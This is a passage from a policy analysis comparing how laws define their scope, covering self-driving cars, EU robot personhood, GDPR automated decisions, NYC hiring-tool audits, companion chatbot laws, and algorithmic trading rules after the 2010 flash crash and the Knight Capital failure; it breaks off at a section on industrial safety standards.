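The state's motor vehicle department soon had to deal with the parking assistants. Its regulation on self-driving cars, published by the Nevada Legislature, took effect in March 2012. It excluded cars with features such as emergency braking, adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, unless the car could also carry out all the mechanical operations of driving. In 2013 legislators added a definition of "autonomous technology", which the Nevada Revised Statutes (2014) describe as the capability to drive a vehicle without a human operator's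 "active control or monitoring". They changed the law again in 2017. Under *NRS 482A.030* (2023), an autonomous vehicle has a system designed to work at level 3, 4 or 5 of the scale published by SAE International, an engineering association. At level 3 the car drives itself in some conditions, but a person must take over on request. At level 4 nobody needs to take over within the system's operating conditions, and at level 5 the car can drive wherever a person could. The chapter's list of definitions in the Nevada Revised Statutes (2024) no longer includes artificial intelligence.

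Nevada therefore replaced a test of human likeness with a test of autonomy. The legislators probably had the same cars in mind both times, since the cars were just as dangerous under either definition. The new definition excludes level 2 cars, which can steer and brake by themselves but require the driver to supervise constantly. Its weakness is that the level depends on how the manufacturer designed the system for use, so a car that does nearly all the driving is excluded if its maker requires someone to watch the road, whether or not the driver does.

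### Electronic persons

The European Parliament came much closer to treating machines as people. In January 2017 its legal affairs committee backed a report by the Luxembourg socialist Mady Delvaux that proposed giving robots legal status as "electronic persons" (The Independent, *EU to vote on declaring robots to be 'electronic persons'*). The full Parliament adopted the resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), on 16 February. The resolution's preamble mentions Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion and the Golem of Prague.

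The proposed definition used much plainer language than the preamble. A "smart robot" had to gain autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with its environment, adapt its behaviour to that environment, be non-living, and have at least a minor physical support. Learning from experience was optional, and a human shape was not required. The definition would have excluded the trading program, regardless of how much money it could lose, because it had no body.

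The idea of electronic personality was mainly meant to help victims get compensation. If a robot's own decisions caused damage and a court could find no person at fault, the victim might get nothing. A company is a legal person that can own money and pay damages, and Parliament wanted the European Commission to consider eventually giving the most sophisticated robots a similar status. It also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, which don't depend on whether robots have minds.

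The resolution could only ask the Commission to propose a law, and the Commission never proposed electronic personality. In 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against it, objecting among other things that it overestimated what robots could do. Critics also feared that manufacturers could use it to escape liability by making an underfunded robot liable instead. By October 2020 Parliament itself had decided that AI systems didn't need legal personality. The Commission proposed a directive on liability for AI in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. The EU revised its general law on defective products in 2024. The new version treats software as a product, whether or not it is part of a robot, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

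Describing robots as human-like drew headlines for the robots proposal but created no legal duty. The rule that became law covers defective products, whether or not they resemble people.

### Decisions without a person

In 1978, after a public outcry over a government plan to link citizens' files, France passed a data protection law that included a function-based rule. The rule restricted the use of automated profiles in decisions that judged someone's behaviour. Officials and companies could not base such a decision solely on a profile, and judges could not base one on a profile at all.

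The EU's 1995 data protection directive adopted a rule like the one for officials and companies, and Article 22 of the GDPR replaced that rule in 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

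The word "solely" lets organisations avoid Article 22 by adding a human approver. Suppose the welfare office from the earlier example appoints an official to approve each fraud flag before it takes effect, and the program produces 400 flags in an eight-hour day. The official has 72 seconds per flag and approves them all. On a literal reading, the decision no longer rests solely on the program and Article 22 doesn't apply, though every applicant gets the same result as before.

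European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines that they revised in 2018. The guidelines require meaningful oversight, rather than a token gesture, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. The court thought the human involvement was little more than symbolic and treated the deactivations as automated decisions. Britain adopted a test of "meaningful human involvement" in a 2025 statute.

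It is still hard to tell from outside whether a review is meaningful. If an official overturns one flag in a thousand, the program may be very accurate or the official may not be reading the files. An inspector could find out by adding obviously wrong flags to the files, but an applicant can't. The French rule for judges avoids this problem because adding a reviewer doesn't make a forbidden profile acceptable. It is also far stricter, since it forbids the profile even as one consideration among many. A version of the rule is still in force.

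In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could more easily automate a decision needed for a contract, even where a person could make it. Firms would then have less reason to add a nominal reviewer, because full automation would more often be legal.

### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 is useful for studying how a law's definition of its scope changes behaviour, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them. Since July 2023, employers may not use an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

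The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 requires employers to report the ratios but sets no minimum.

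Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), whether the law covers a tool depends on how the tool works and how much it influences the employer's decision. A computer must at least partly choose the tool's inputs or how much weight each gets, so the law excludes a scoring sheet whose rules a manager wrote. The employer must also rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other single criterion, or use it to overrule conclusions reached from other factors.

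The second of these conditions has odd results. Suppose an employer combines a software score with an interview.

| Weight of software score | Weight of other criteria | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | Interview 49% | Yes |
| 50% | Interview 50% | No |
| 34% | Interview 33%, references 33% | Yes |

These results assume that the employer never uses the score to overrule the interview. The software has more influence in the second case than in the third, but the law requires an audit only in the third. Applicants can't check the weights, and an employer can change them without changing the software.

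For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search employers' websites for audits and notices in the autumn of 2023, with up to half an hour for each employer. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among 391 employers. The rates were only slightly higher among the 267 employers that had open jobs in New York City at the time, with 14 audit reports and 12 notices.

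These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might not know about the law, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. The students also didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see any notices that employers emailed to candidates. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can confirm compliance but never noncompliance. Their sample consisted largely of firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

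Of 26 employers that answered an inquiry, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used these tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs, so the law had led it to avoid the tools there instead of checking them for bias. Another employer in the study published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool.

Publishing an audit can also be risky, because a low ratio could help an applicant sue for discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. If the auditors are right, the published audits make the tools on the market look much fairer than they are.

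A longer search also found few audits. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found 116 by November 2024, and only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had one. They contrast this with an industry report that more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants, but the comparison overstates the gap because much tracking software only stores and sorts applications. They also cite research on public comments about the draft rules, which found that industry lobbying helped shape the definition.

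Weak enforcement is another reason for the low numbers. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), city officials found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The auditors also placed test calls to the city's hotline, which misrouted 75 percent of them, a problem that a better definition wouldn't fix. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, add that the city often failed to ask its own technical office whether a tool met the definition.

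The city agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations, and it now has a more aggressive enforcer in Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has headed the department since early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires the city to study how such tools affect employees, but employers must still apply the 2023 rule.

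Connecticut's broader definition takes effect in October 2027. Cunningham and Witt report that it covers technology that processes personal data if the output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision. The software that counted for 50 percent would very likely qualify, and a hand-written scoring program might too. The duties are lighter, however, because employers must notify applicants but don't have to commission an audit.

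### Government lists of AI

Governments have the same difficulty when they try to list their own AI. A presidential order of December 2020 required US federal agencies to compile public inventories of their AI uses, and Congress later put the requirement into law. The White House budget office uses a statutory definition that includes a system "designed to think or act like a human", the kind of comparison that Krafft and colleagues criticise. This is only one of several alternative criteria in the definition.

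Under the budget office's current memorandum, from April 2025, no system is too simple to qualify as AI. But the memorandum excludes robotic process automation (software that repeats clerical steps such as copying figures between forms) and any other system whose behaviour depends only on human-written rules. A simple regression therefore belongs on the list, while a large set of hand-written rules for denying benefits doesn't. The memorandum reserves its strictest duties for "high-impact" uses, where the output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects. "Principal" is harder to evade than "solely", because the output is still a principal basis for the decision if an agency adds a reviewer who follows it.

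The 2024 inventories listed more than 1,700 uses, a count that depends on agencies' judgment as well as their software. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, examined 20 agencies' inventories and found missing or inaccurate information in 15 of them. An agency that calls a tool rule-based doesn't have to list it, so readers of the inventory can't check that judgment.

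State and city governments have had similar trouble. New York City also relies on its agencies to report their own tools, and its list reached a record length in March, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight* reports that New York State's auditors found the Office for the Aging wasn't sure whether the state's AI policy covered a talking companion device for older people. The motor vehicle department had exempted its facial recognition system from review, although the state's guidelines clearly counted such systems as AI. BABL AI sells AI audits and has an interest in such gaps, but the uncertainty over the companion device still suggests that human likeness doesn't reliably attract official scrutiny.

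### Companion chatbots

Two recent laws define the systems they cover by human likeness. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by showing anthropomorphic features and sustaining a relationship. New York State has had a narrower law on AI companions since November 2025.

Chinese rules that took effect on 15 July 2026 cover services that simulate a person's personality, thinking and style of communication to provide "sustained emotional interaction", as translated in Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). The draft, published in December 2025, referred to emotional interaction without requiring it to be sustained. The final rules also exempt customer service, work assistants, and tools for study or research, unless they involve such interaction, according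 to *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (香港中通社, Hong Kong China News Agency, 2026).

| | California | China |
|---|---|---|
| Main exclusions | Customer service and productivity bots, game characters that keep to the game, basic voice assistants | Customer service, work, study and research tools without sustained emotional interaction |
| Notice that the user is talking to AI | If a reasonable person could be misled | Required, with further warnings when a user shows signs of dependence |
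| Reminder during long use | At least every three hours, for users known to be minors | After more than two hours of continuous use |
| Special limits for minors | Measures against sexually explicit material | No virtual romantic partners or relatives |
| Response to a crisis | A published protocol on suicide and self-harm | Intervention in cases of extreme distress |

Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports the ban on virtual partners and relatives for minors. Under California's law, anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

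The product's name matters little under either law. According to an analysis by the consultancy PwC, reported in *中國擬人化AI服務新規上路 防範情感操縱成企業合規新挑戰* (吳, 2026), a Chinese service can't avoid the law by calling itself a virtual assistant or virtual employee, because regulators will look at whether users treat it as almost human and may become dependent on it. California's phrase "capable of meeting" social needs could also cover a general chatbot that its maker never advertised as a companion.

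Supporters of such laws can argue that human likeness is a hazard. A user may tell a chatbot her secrets because it seems to listen, and pay for another month because leaving feels like abandoning a friend. The same words on a plain web page would be much less likely to have these effects. A companion chatbot without a personality would lose much of its power to create attachment, so lawmakers who focus on its human likeness are focusing on the risk. The comparison with people was a poor guide to the risk from Nevada's cars, because a car that drove in an inhuman way could still run someone over.

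The argument is stronger for deception than for dependence. Someone who mistakes a chatbot for a person can't judge sensibly how far to trust it, and a notice corrects the mistake. But people can become attached to a machine while knowing what it is, as Darling's work on robots suggests, and reminding them may change little. Xinhua quotes Wang Zhechen, a psychology researcher at Fudan University, who says that children and older adults are prone to attachment because AI is always available, endlessly patient and unfailingly compliant. No human friend has all of these qualities, so part of the attraction may come from the ways a chatbot differs from a person.

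People can also become dependent on products that do not resemble humans. China already limits how long minors may play online games, and its two-hour reminder for chatbots resembles those limits. A function-based rule against designs that encourage compulsive use could cover games, video feeds and chatbots. But it would miss other harms, such as a chatbot encouraging a user's suicidal thoughts in a single short conversation.

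The evidence on dependence is still thin. Xinhua cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, in which over 20 percent said they "only wanted to chat with AI" and not with real people. That number is worrying, but a single survey can't show whether chatbots caused this preference or whether lonely children were more likely to seek them out.

China's rules also serve purposes unrelated to attachment. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026) lists the banned conduct, starting with content that endangers national security or incites subversion, and puts emotional dependence and manipulation further down. The government would presumably object just as much to criticism from a chatbot that sounded mechanical.

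These laws are the clearest support so far for the idea that human likeness affects legal coverage, because their duties explicitly depend on it. Two rival explanations also fit, since companion chatbots had no regulator of their own and California's legislators acted after parents blamed chatbots for their children's suicides. A humanoid robot that moves boxes and greets people would probably fall outside both laws, because it doesn't offer anyone a relationship.

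## Algorithmic trading: rules that never mention AI

A trading program has nothing human about it, unlike a companion chatbot, but firms that use trading programs face much more demanding safety duties than firms that offer companion chatbots. The main financial rules that impose these duties in the EU and the US don't refer to robots, AI or any human trait.

### How a trading program works

Suppose a pension fund wants to sell a million shares. If its broker offered them all at once, the price would probably drop before most of them sold. So the broker uses a program that splits the sale into small orders. The program decides whether and when to send an order, at what price and for how many shares, and when to change or cancel an order that nobody has accepted.

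The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually known as RTS 6, calls this an order execution algorithm. An investment decision algorithm first decides what to buy or sell. A firm can connect the two so that no person takes part in any individual trade.

Either algorithm can be very simple. A programmer could set the pension fund's program to sell 10 percent of the number of shares the market traded in the previous minute, but never for less than €20 a share. If the market traded 50,000 shares, the program would offer 5,000 in the next minute. This takes a few lines of code and no machine learning. Another firm might use a trained model that predicts the price a second ahead and sets its orders based on that prediction.

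A faulty trading program repeats its error every time the conditions recur, perhaps thousands of times before anyone looks at a screen, whereas a trader who misjudges a price makes one bad trade and can stop. Other firms' programs react to the resulting prices within milliseconds. The firm's staff have to notice that something is wrong, find out which program is responsible, and decide whether switching it off would make matters worse.

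### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a US mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. According to the official account by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), the fund's program was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

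Linking sales to volume usually makes sense because a busy market tends to have plenty of buyers, but that afternoon the market was busy and buyers were scarce. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell at very high speed, first bought many of the contracts, then began selling as other buyers disappeared. Their trades added to the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. If the market traded 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program's sales target for the next would be 900. If volume then rose to 80,000, the target would rise to 7,200, however far the price had fallen. During the crash, actual volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day.

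The fund sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, and the E-mini's price fell by 5.1 percent. The same fund had made a sale of similar size within the previous year. According to The TRADE's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun*, the program used for that sale also took account of price and time, and people did some of the trading by hand. The first 75,000 contracts took five hours, an average of 250 a minute, which is about a tenth of the rate on 6 May. The program's settings probably explain much of the difference, but not all of it, because the market was calmer on the earlier occasion.

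At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. By then, outstanding buy orders had shrunk to less than 1 percent of their level at the start of the day. Prices stabilised after the pause, and the E-mini rose 6.4 percent over the next 23 minutes. Many individual shares kept falling for a while. More than 20,000 trades, many of them for ordinary investors, took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below those of a few minutes earlier, though the exchanges later cancelled these trades. CNNMoney (2010) reported that the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points at its worst, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value.

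Journalists and politicians quickly blamed "high-frequency trading", and some people wanted to ban it. In a survey that June, over 80 percent of American retail financial advisers named "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" as the main contributor to the day's volatility. Kirilenko and colleagues used records that identify the account behind each trade and found that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. As prices fell, these traders bought or sold the last few contracts available at the best price before slower traders could, which sped up each price movement.

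The official account drew on an early version of the analysis behind this finding, so the two are not independent. The account also turned out to be incomplete. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with using a program that day to place large orders he intended to cancel, a practice known as "spoofing". He later pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing. How much he contributed to the crash is still disputed.

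The public reaction suggests that a label can attract attention even when it doesn't evoke anything humanlike. "High-frequency trading" sounds fast, technical and slightly sinister, and it became the popular name for the problem. But the program that set off the selling belonged to an ordinary mutual fund and was probably much cruder than the high-frequency programs people wanted to ban.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

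Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a 45-minute fault cost the firm more than $460 million.

Knight used a program called a router to split each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and didn't check whether Power Peg still worked.

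In July 2012 Knight's programmers wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program serving small investors. To switch it on, they reused a setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician then copied the new code to seven of Knight's eight servers but missed the eighth. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with the reused setting reached that server and activated Power Peg, which no longer had a working check for when to stop.

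While processing 212 small customer orders, the router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had never meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading during that time, and the price moved by more than 10 percent.

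People at Knight had several chances to stop this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them. At the opening, senior employees saw shares piling up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't linked the limit to anything that could block orders. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth.

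The incident involved no machine learning. The router followed instructions that people had written, so it probably wouldn't count as an AI system under the EU AI Act. But it acted without anyone's approval, and the people who eventually intervened made things worse.

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013), less than 3 percent of what the error had already cost the firm.

### A typing error in 2022

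The Nordic flash crash began with a human error on 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain. A trader at Citigroup's London office wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but he typed 58 million into the field for the number of units, which created an order worth $444 billion.

Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the order. The other $189 billion went to an execution algorithm, which began selling it in pieces as it would any other order. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order. Sweden's main share index briefly fell by about 8 percent, and other Nordic markets dropped too.

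The trader had seen a pop-up warning but could dismiss it without reading it all. Citigroup had no absolute limit that would have rejected the whole basket. In 2024, British regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million for failures in its controls.

Both the human instruction and the algorithm played a part in this error. The algorithm worked exactly as its designers intended, but the instruction was absurd. A rule that covered only systems that act entirely on their own might well not have applied.

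### What counts as algorithmic trading in the EU

The EU's rules come from MiFID II, a 2014 directive on financial markets. Under its definition, trading is algorithmic if a computer algorithm automatically determines "individual parameters of orders" with "limited or no human intervention". These parameters include whether to start an order, its timing, price or quantity, and how to manage it afterwards. The definition excludes systems that only pass orders to an exchange, confirm them or process completed trades. Britain kept the definition after leaving the EU, and it appears in the FCA's *algorithmic trading* glossary entry.

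A firm can't avoid the rules by having a trader approve each order, according to a February 2026 briefing for national supervisors from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator. Under the briefing, which ESMA (2026) describes as a non-binding tool, trading is algorithmic if an algorithm sets even one parameter for a purpose other than routing or later processing. A trader's approval doesn't alter this, because the algorithm still chose the price or the quantity.

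A more detailed EU regulation supports the regulator's interpretation, even though that interpretation gives the words "limited or no human intervention" very little effect and a firm could object that lawmakers must have meant something by them. In the British version, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading*, a system has limited or no human intervention if it makes decisions at any of the stages of initiating, generating, routing or executing orders.

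A trading firm therefore gains nothing by adding a nominal approver, as an organisation might under the GDPR.

The table applies the trading definition and the AI Act's definition to five possible systems.

| System | Algorithmic trading? | "AI system"? |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written program that splits a large order into smaller ones | Yes | Probably not |
| Trained model that sets prices and sends orders | Yes | Yes |
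| Trained model that sets prices, with a trader approving each order | Yes | Yes |
| Trained model that alerts a trader, who decides on the order and enters it by hand | No | Yes |
| Simple router that only chooses the exchange | No | Probably not |

Neither definition predicts the other. To apply the trading rules, nobody has to decide whether a program infers anything.

The fourth system shows a weakness in the trading rules. If a trader always accepts the model's suggestions and types them in, the model in effect runs the trading, but ESMA excludes algorithms that only inform a trader of an opportunity, as long as the order isn't algorithmic. The exclusion is still defensible. Typing limits how fast a mistake can do damage, and Knight's router could hardly have caused so much if someone had needed to enter 4 million trades by hand. But the Citigroup trader needed to type only one wrong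 number, because an algorithm then took over.

The definition also leaves room for disagreement about what to count. ESMA warns that, without a shared understanding of "algorithm", firms may report too few of them and fail to apply the required controls and tests. The risk is greater when a firm buys software without knowing that it contains an algorithm. Firms also differ over what makes a separate trading strategy. Some treat trading in many products and markets as one strategy, while others claim to have thousands, so supervisors struggle to compare firms' strategies or tell which one caused a disturbance. A rule based on function avoids the argument over what AI is, but firms can still describe their systems in ways that hide them from supervisors.

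### What firms have to do

*Article 17 Algorithmic trading* of MiFID II requires a firm that uses trading algorithms to notify its national regulator and the regulator of each exchange where it trades as a member. The firm's national regulator can then ask for a description of its strategies, limits, controls and tests, and can demand more information at any time. RTS 6 adds the technical details.

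| Duty | What a firm must do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Check, away from the live market, that a program behaves as intended and works in stressed conditions | The firm designs its own tests |
| Price and size limits | Automatically block orders with extreme prices, values or volumes | The firm chooses the limits |
| Repeat limit | Disable a system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated person re-enables it | The firm chooses the number |
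| Real-time monitoring | Generate alerts within five seconds of a problem | A person may still have to respond |
| Kill function | Be able to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately | Completed trades remain |
| Stress test | Run systems at twice the highest message count and trading volume of the past six months | A crisis could exceed this |
| Self-assessment | Review all systems and controls every year and correct any deficiencies | The firm judges itself |

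Several of these duties address what went wrong at Knight. The European Commission requires a firm to record who changed its trading software, who approved the change, and when. A person designated by senior management must authorise each new algorithm or substantial update. At Knight, nobody checked the technician's work, and the SEC concluded that a simple check by a second person could have prevented the incident.

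The automatic limits are probably more useful than the alerts. Knight was making about 1,500 trades a second, so more than 7,000 could go through before an alert arrived if it took the permitted five seconds, and staff would then have to understand it. A kill function would also have done little about trades the exchanges had already completed. The repeat limit would have helped most, provided the firm had set a sensible number, because it stops a program before anyone understands what the program is doing.

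A firm could pass the stress test and still be unprepared for a day like the flash crash. If its busiest day in the past six months involved 40 million messages, it must show that its systems can handle 80 million. In the flash crash, E-mini trading per minute reached nearly eight times its level earlier that day. The comparison isn't exact, since a six-month peak is already well above an ordinary morning's volume.

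The 2022 crash led European supervisors to examine in 2024 how firms used pre-trade controls. Most firms had them, but ESMA found that practices differed widely and were "not always robust". Its briefing distinguishes a soft block, which warns a trader, from a hard block, which a trader can't override alone. Firms must have hard blocks and apply limits to the whole order as well as to the pieces an algorithm cuts it into. A limit on the pieces alone would not have stopped Citigroup's $189 billion order, because each piece could have looked normal.

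### Where AI comes in

ESMA acknowledges that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, and it applies the existing duties to AI instead. Retraining a machine learning component, for instance, is a change that may require new tests. Firms should also watch for small adjustments that accumulate until a model behaves quite differently from the version they tested. They should allow for unexpected signals from neural networks and other advanced models when they set their limits. Compliance staff must understand in general how the firm's algorithms work, so the firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions.

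The AI Act adds few requirements for trading systems that use AI, because its list of high-risk uses, which is subject to yearly review, omits trading. A trading system that deals directly with ordinary people may have to tell them that it is AI, but most trading programs deal only with exchanges. The requirements to test a trading program that uses machine learning, limit it and be able to stop it come instead from a law that doesn't mention AI.

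This division of labour could be sensible, because repeating the trading rules in the AI Act would cost firms money and might not make anyone safer. But it depends on financial supervisors having staff who can examine a trained model, which takes different skills from checking a price limit.

### The United States

The SEC's market access rule applies to brokers with direct access to a market, whether a person or a program generates the orders, so it doesn't need to define an algorithm. A broker must have controls that block orders that appear erroneous or exceed preset credit or capital limits. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

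The rule was already in force when Knight's router failed. Knight had assessed its own controls and concluded that they complied, but the SEC found that it had mostly listed the controls it already had. It hadn't asked what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive's certificate was also defective, because a drafting mistake made it state only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The EU's yearly self-assessment could fail in the same way, since a firm that hasn't imagined a particular fault is unlikely to test for it.

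In 2015 the CFTC, which regulates US futures trading, proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. It would have required firms to test their algorithms and control their risks, much as the EU does, and some trading firms would have had to register for the first time. The most contentious part would have let officials inspect a firm's source code without a subpoena. Trading firms objected strongly because they regard their code as their most valuable secret. A revised version in 2016 added safeguards for the code but didn't end the dispute.

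The CFTC withdrew Regulation AT in 2020 and replaced it that December with three principles for futures exchanges. An exchange must have rules to prevent and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, must subject all electronic orders to risk controls before they can trade, and must report significant disruptions. The exchanges largely decide how to do this. Supporters thought the principles were flexible enough to still apply as technology changed, while critics thought they mostly described what exchanges already did.

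In July 2023 the SEC proposed a much broader rule, which would have required brokers and investment advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest that arise when they use "predictive data analytics" with investors. An app that nudged users to trade more often because the broker earned money from each trade would have been an obvious target. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, often presented the rule as a response to AI. But its text covered almost any computational method that predicts or guides investment behaviour, and critics complained that it reached ordinary spreadsheets. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, under new leadership.

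Critics of the SEC's definition made the same complaint that people had made about the first draft of the EU AI Act, even though the SEC's definition depended on what a technology does. Defining a law's scope by function therefore doesn't guarantee a sensible scope. A firm can check whether a system "sets the price of an order", but "guides investment behaviour" describes much of what a financial firm does.

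### Why the duties are strict

European trading firms have some of the most detailed legal duties, even though their programs don't seem human and the rules don't call them AI. If lawmakers imposed heavy duties mainly because a machine seemed human or was called AI, these firms should have some of the lightest. This counts against a simple version of the human-likeness explanation, at least for the strictness of legal duties. It doesn't show that human likeness never matters, since nobody knows how legislators would have treated a trading program that seemed human.

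One reply is that disasters had to come first. The Senate Banking Committee's *Senate Hearing 111-774* (2010) took place only two weeks after the flash crash, and in testimony to Congress the SEC described plans to pause trading in any share whose price moved too far. The EU adopted MiFID II four years later, when regulators still clearly remembered the crash and Knight's losses. Its kill function and repeat limit look very much like responses to particular failures.

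The flash crash doesn't fully explain these rules. The SEC proposed the market access rule in January 2010, almost four months before the crash, because it was already worried about brokers that let customers trade directly on exchanges without adequate checks. The crash may have helped the rule get adopted, but it can't have inspired it. The crash explains futures regulation even less well. The selling began in E-mini futures, which the CFTC regulates, yet the CFTC ended up with much lighter rules than the EU, where the crash did not begin. A disaster can put a subject on the agenda, but industry resistance and a regulator's preferences seem to have a large influence on the resulting rules.

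A better explanation for these rules is that finance already had regulators. The SEC, the CFTC and Europe's financial supervisors already licensed firms, collected trading records and employed people who understood markets, so they could add duties for algorithms to their existing systems. But having a regulator doesn't explain how strict the duties became, since the CFTC had powers similar to the SEC's and chose principles instead of detailed rules.

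Critics can also argue that these rules protect orderly markets rather than the wider public. RTS 6 requires firms to check whether a program might disrupt trading or break a market's rules, but not whether its trading benefits anyone outside the market. Banks, funds and exchanges all lose money when prices become meaningless, so the industry had its own reasons to accept controls, even while it fought over source code. Lonely people who use chatbots have no comparable organisation. On this view, strict trading rules show that powerful firms can get protection from one another's mistakes.

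This criticism has some merit. Kirilenko and colleagues think that events like the flash crash probably do little to impair the market's basic job of allocating resources and risks. But ordinary savers also own shares through pension funds, and many of the worst-priced trades on 6 May came from small investors' orders. Protecting the market protects these people too, though less directly than a guard on a machine protects its operator. The criticism is mostly about whom the law protects. It gives little support to the idea that human likeness explains which systems get scrutiny, because the firms that wanted orderly markets didn't care whether a faulty program resembled a person.

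The last reply is that few people outside finance follow the regulation of algorithmic trading. Most of the evidence of public concern in 2010 comes from financial newspapers, financial advisers and a banking committee. A humanoid robot that falls over is more likely to make the evening news than a rule about price limits. If so, human likeness could explain much of what the public notices, even though it explains almost nothing about the duties of a trading firm. The flash crash is some evidence against this, because for a while people were frightened enough of a machine with no human features to demand a ban.

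## Industrial control and machinery: rules based on hazard

A faulty control system in a chemical plant can kill people. For decades, engineers and lawmakers have based safety rules for such systems mostly on how bad an accident would be, and seldom on what kind of software runs the plant. In 2026 the EU had to decide whether to regulate machines containing AI this way or under the AI Act.

### Control loops and emergency shutdowns

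Suppose a reactor makes a chemical at 80°C, and the reaction gives off heat. A sensor measures the temperature and sends the reading to a controller, which compares it with the target. If the temperature reaches 84°C, the controller opens a cooling valve further, then closes it again as the temperature falls. Engineers call this a control loop because each action changes the next measurement. A large plant can have thousands of loops, and the operators mostly choose the targets.

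A control loop can fail, for example if the cooling valve sticks. A well-designed plant therefore has a separate emergency shutdown system with its own sensors, logic and valves. In this reactor, it cuts off the raw material when the temperature reaches 110°C. Designers often install three sensors and have the system act when any two show a dangerous reading, so that one broken sensor can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one. They also tend to choose valves with a spring that closes them if the power fails.

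The shutdown does not need anyone's approval. An operator can usually start one by pressing a button, but good practice makes it hard to prevent one, and many plants require written permission before anyone disables a sensor for maintenance. Plant engineers worry about people intervening wrongly, for example when an operator switches off the protection because he thinks the alarm is false. They worry about this at least as much as about nobody being able to intervene in time, which is the usual fear about autonomous systems.

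### How IEC 61508 sets strictness

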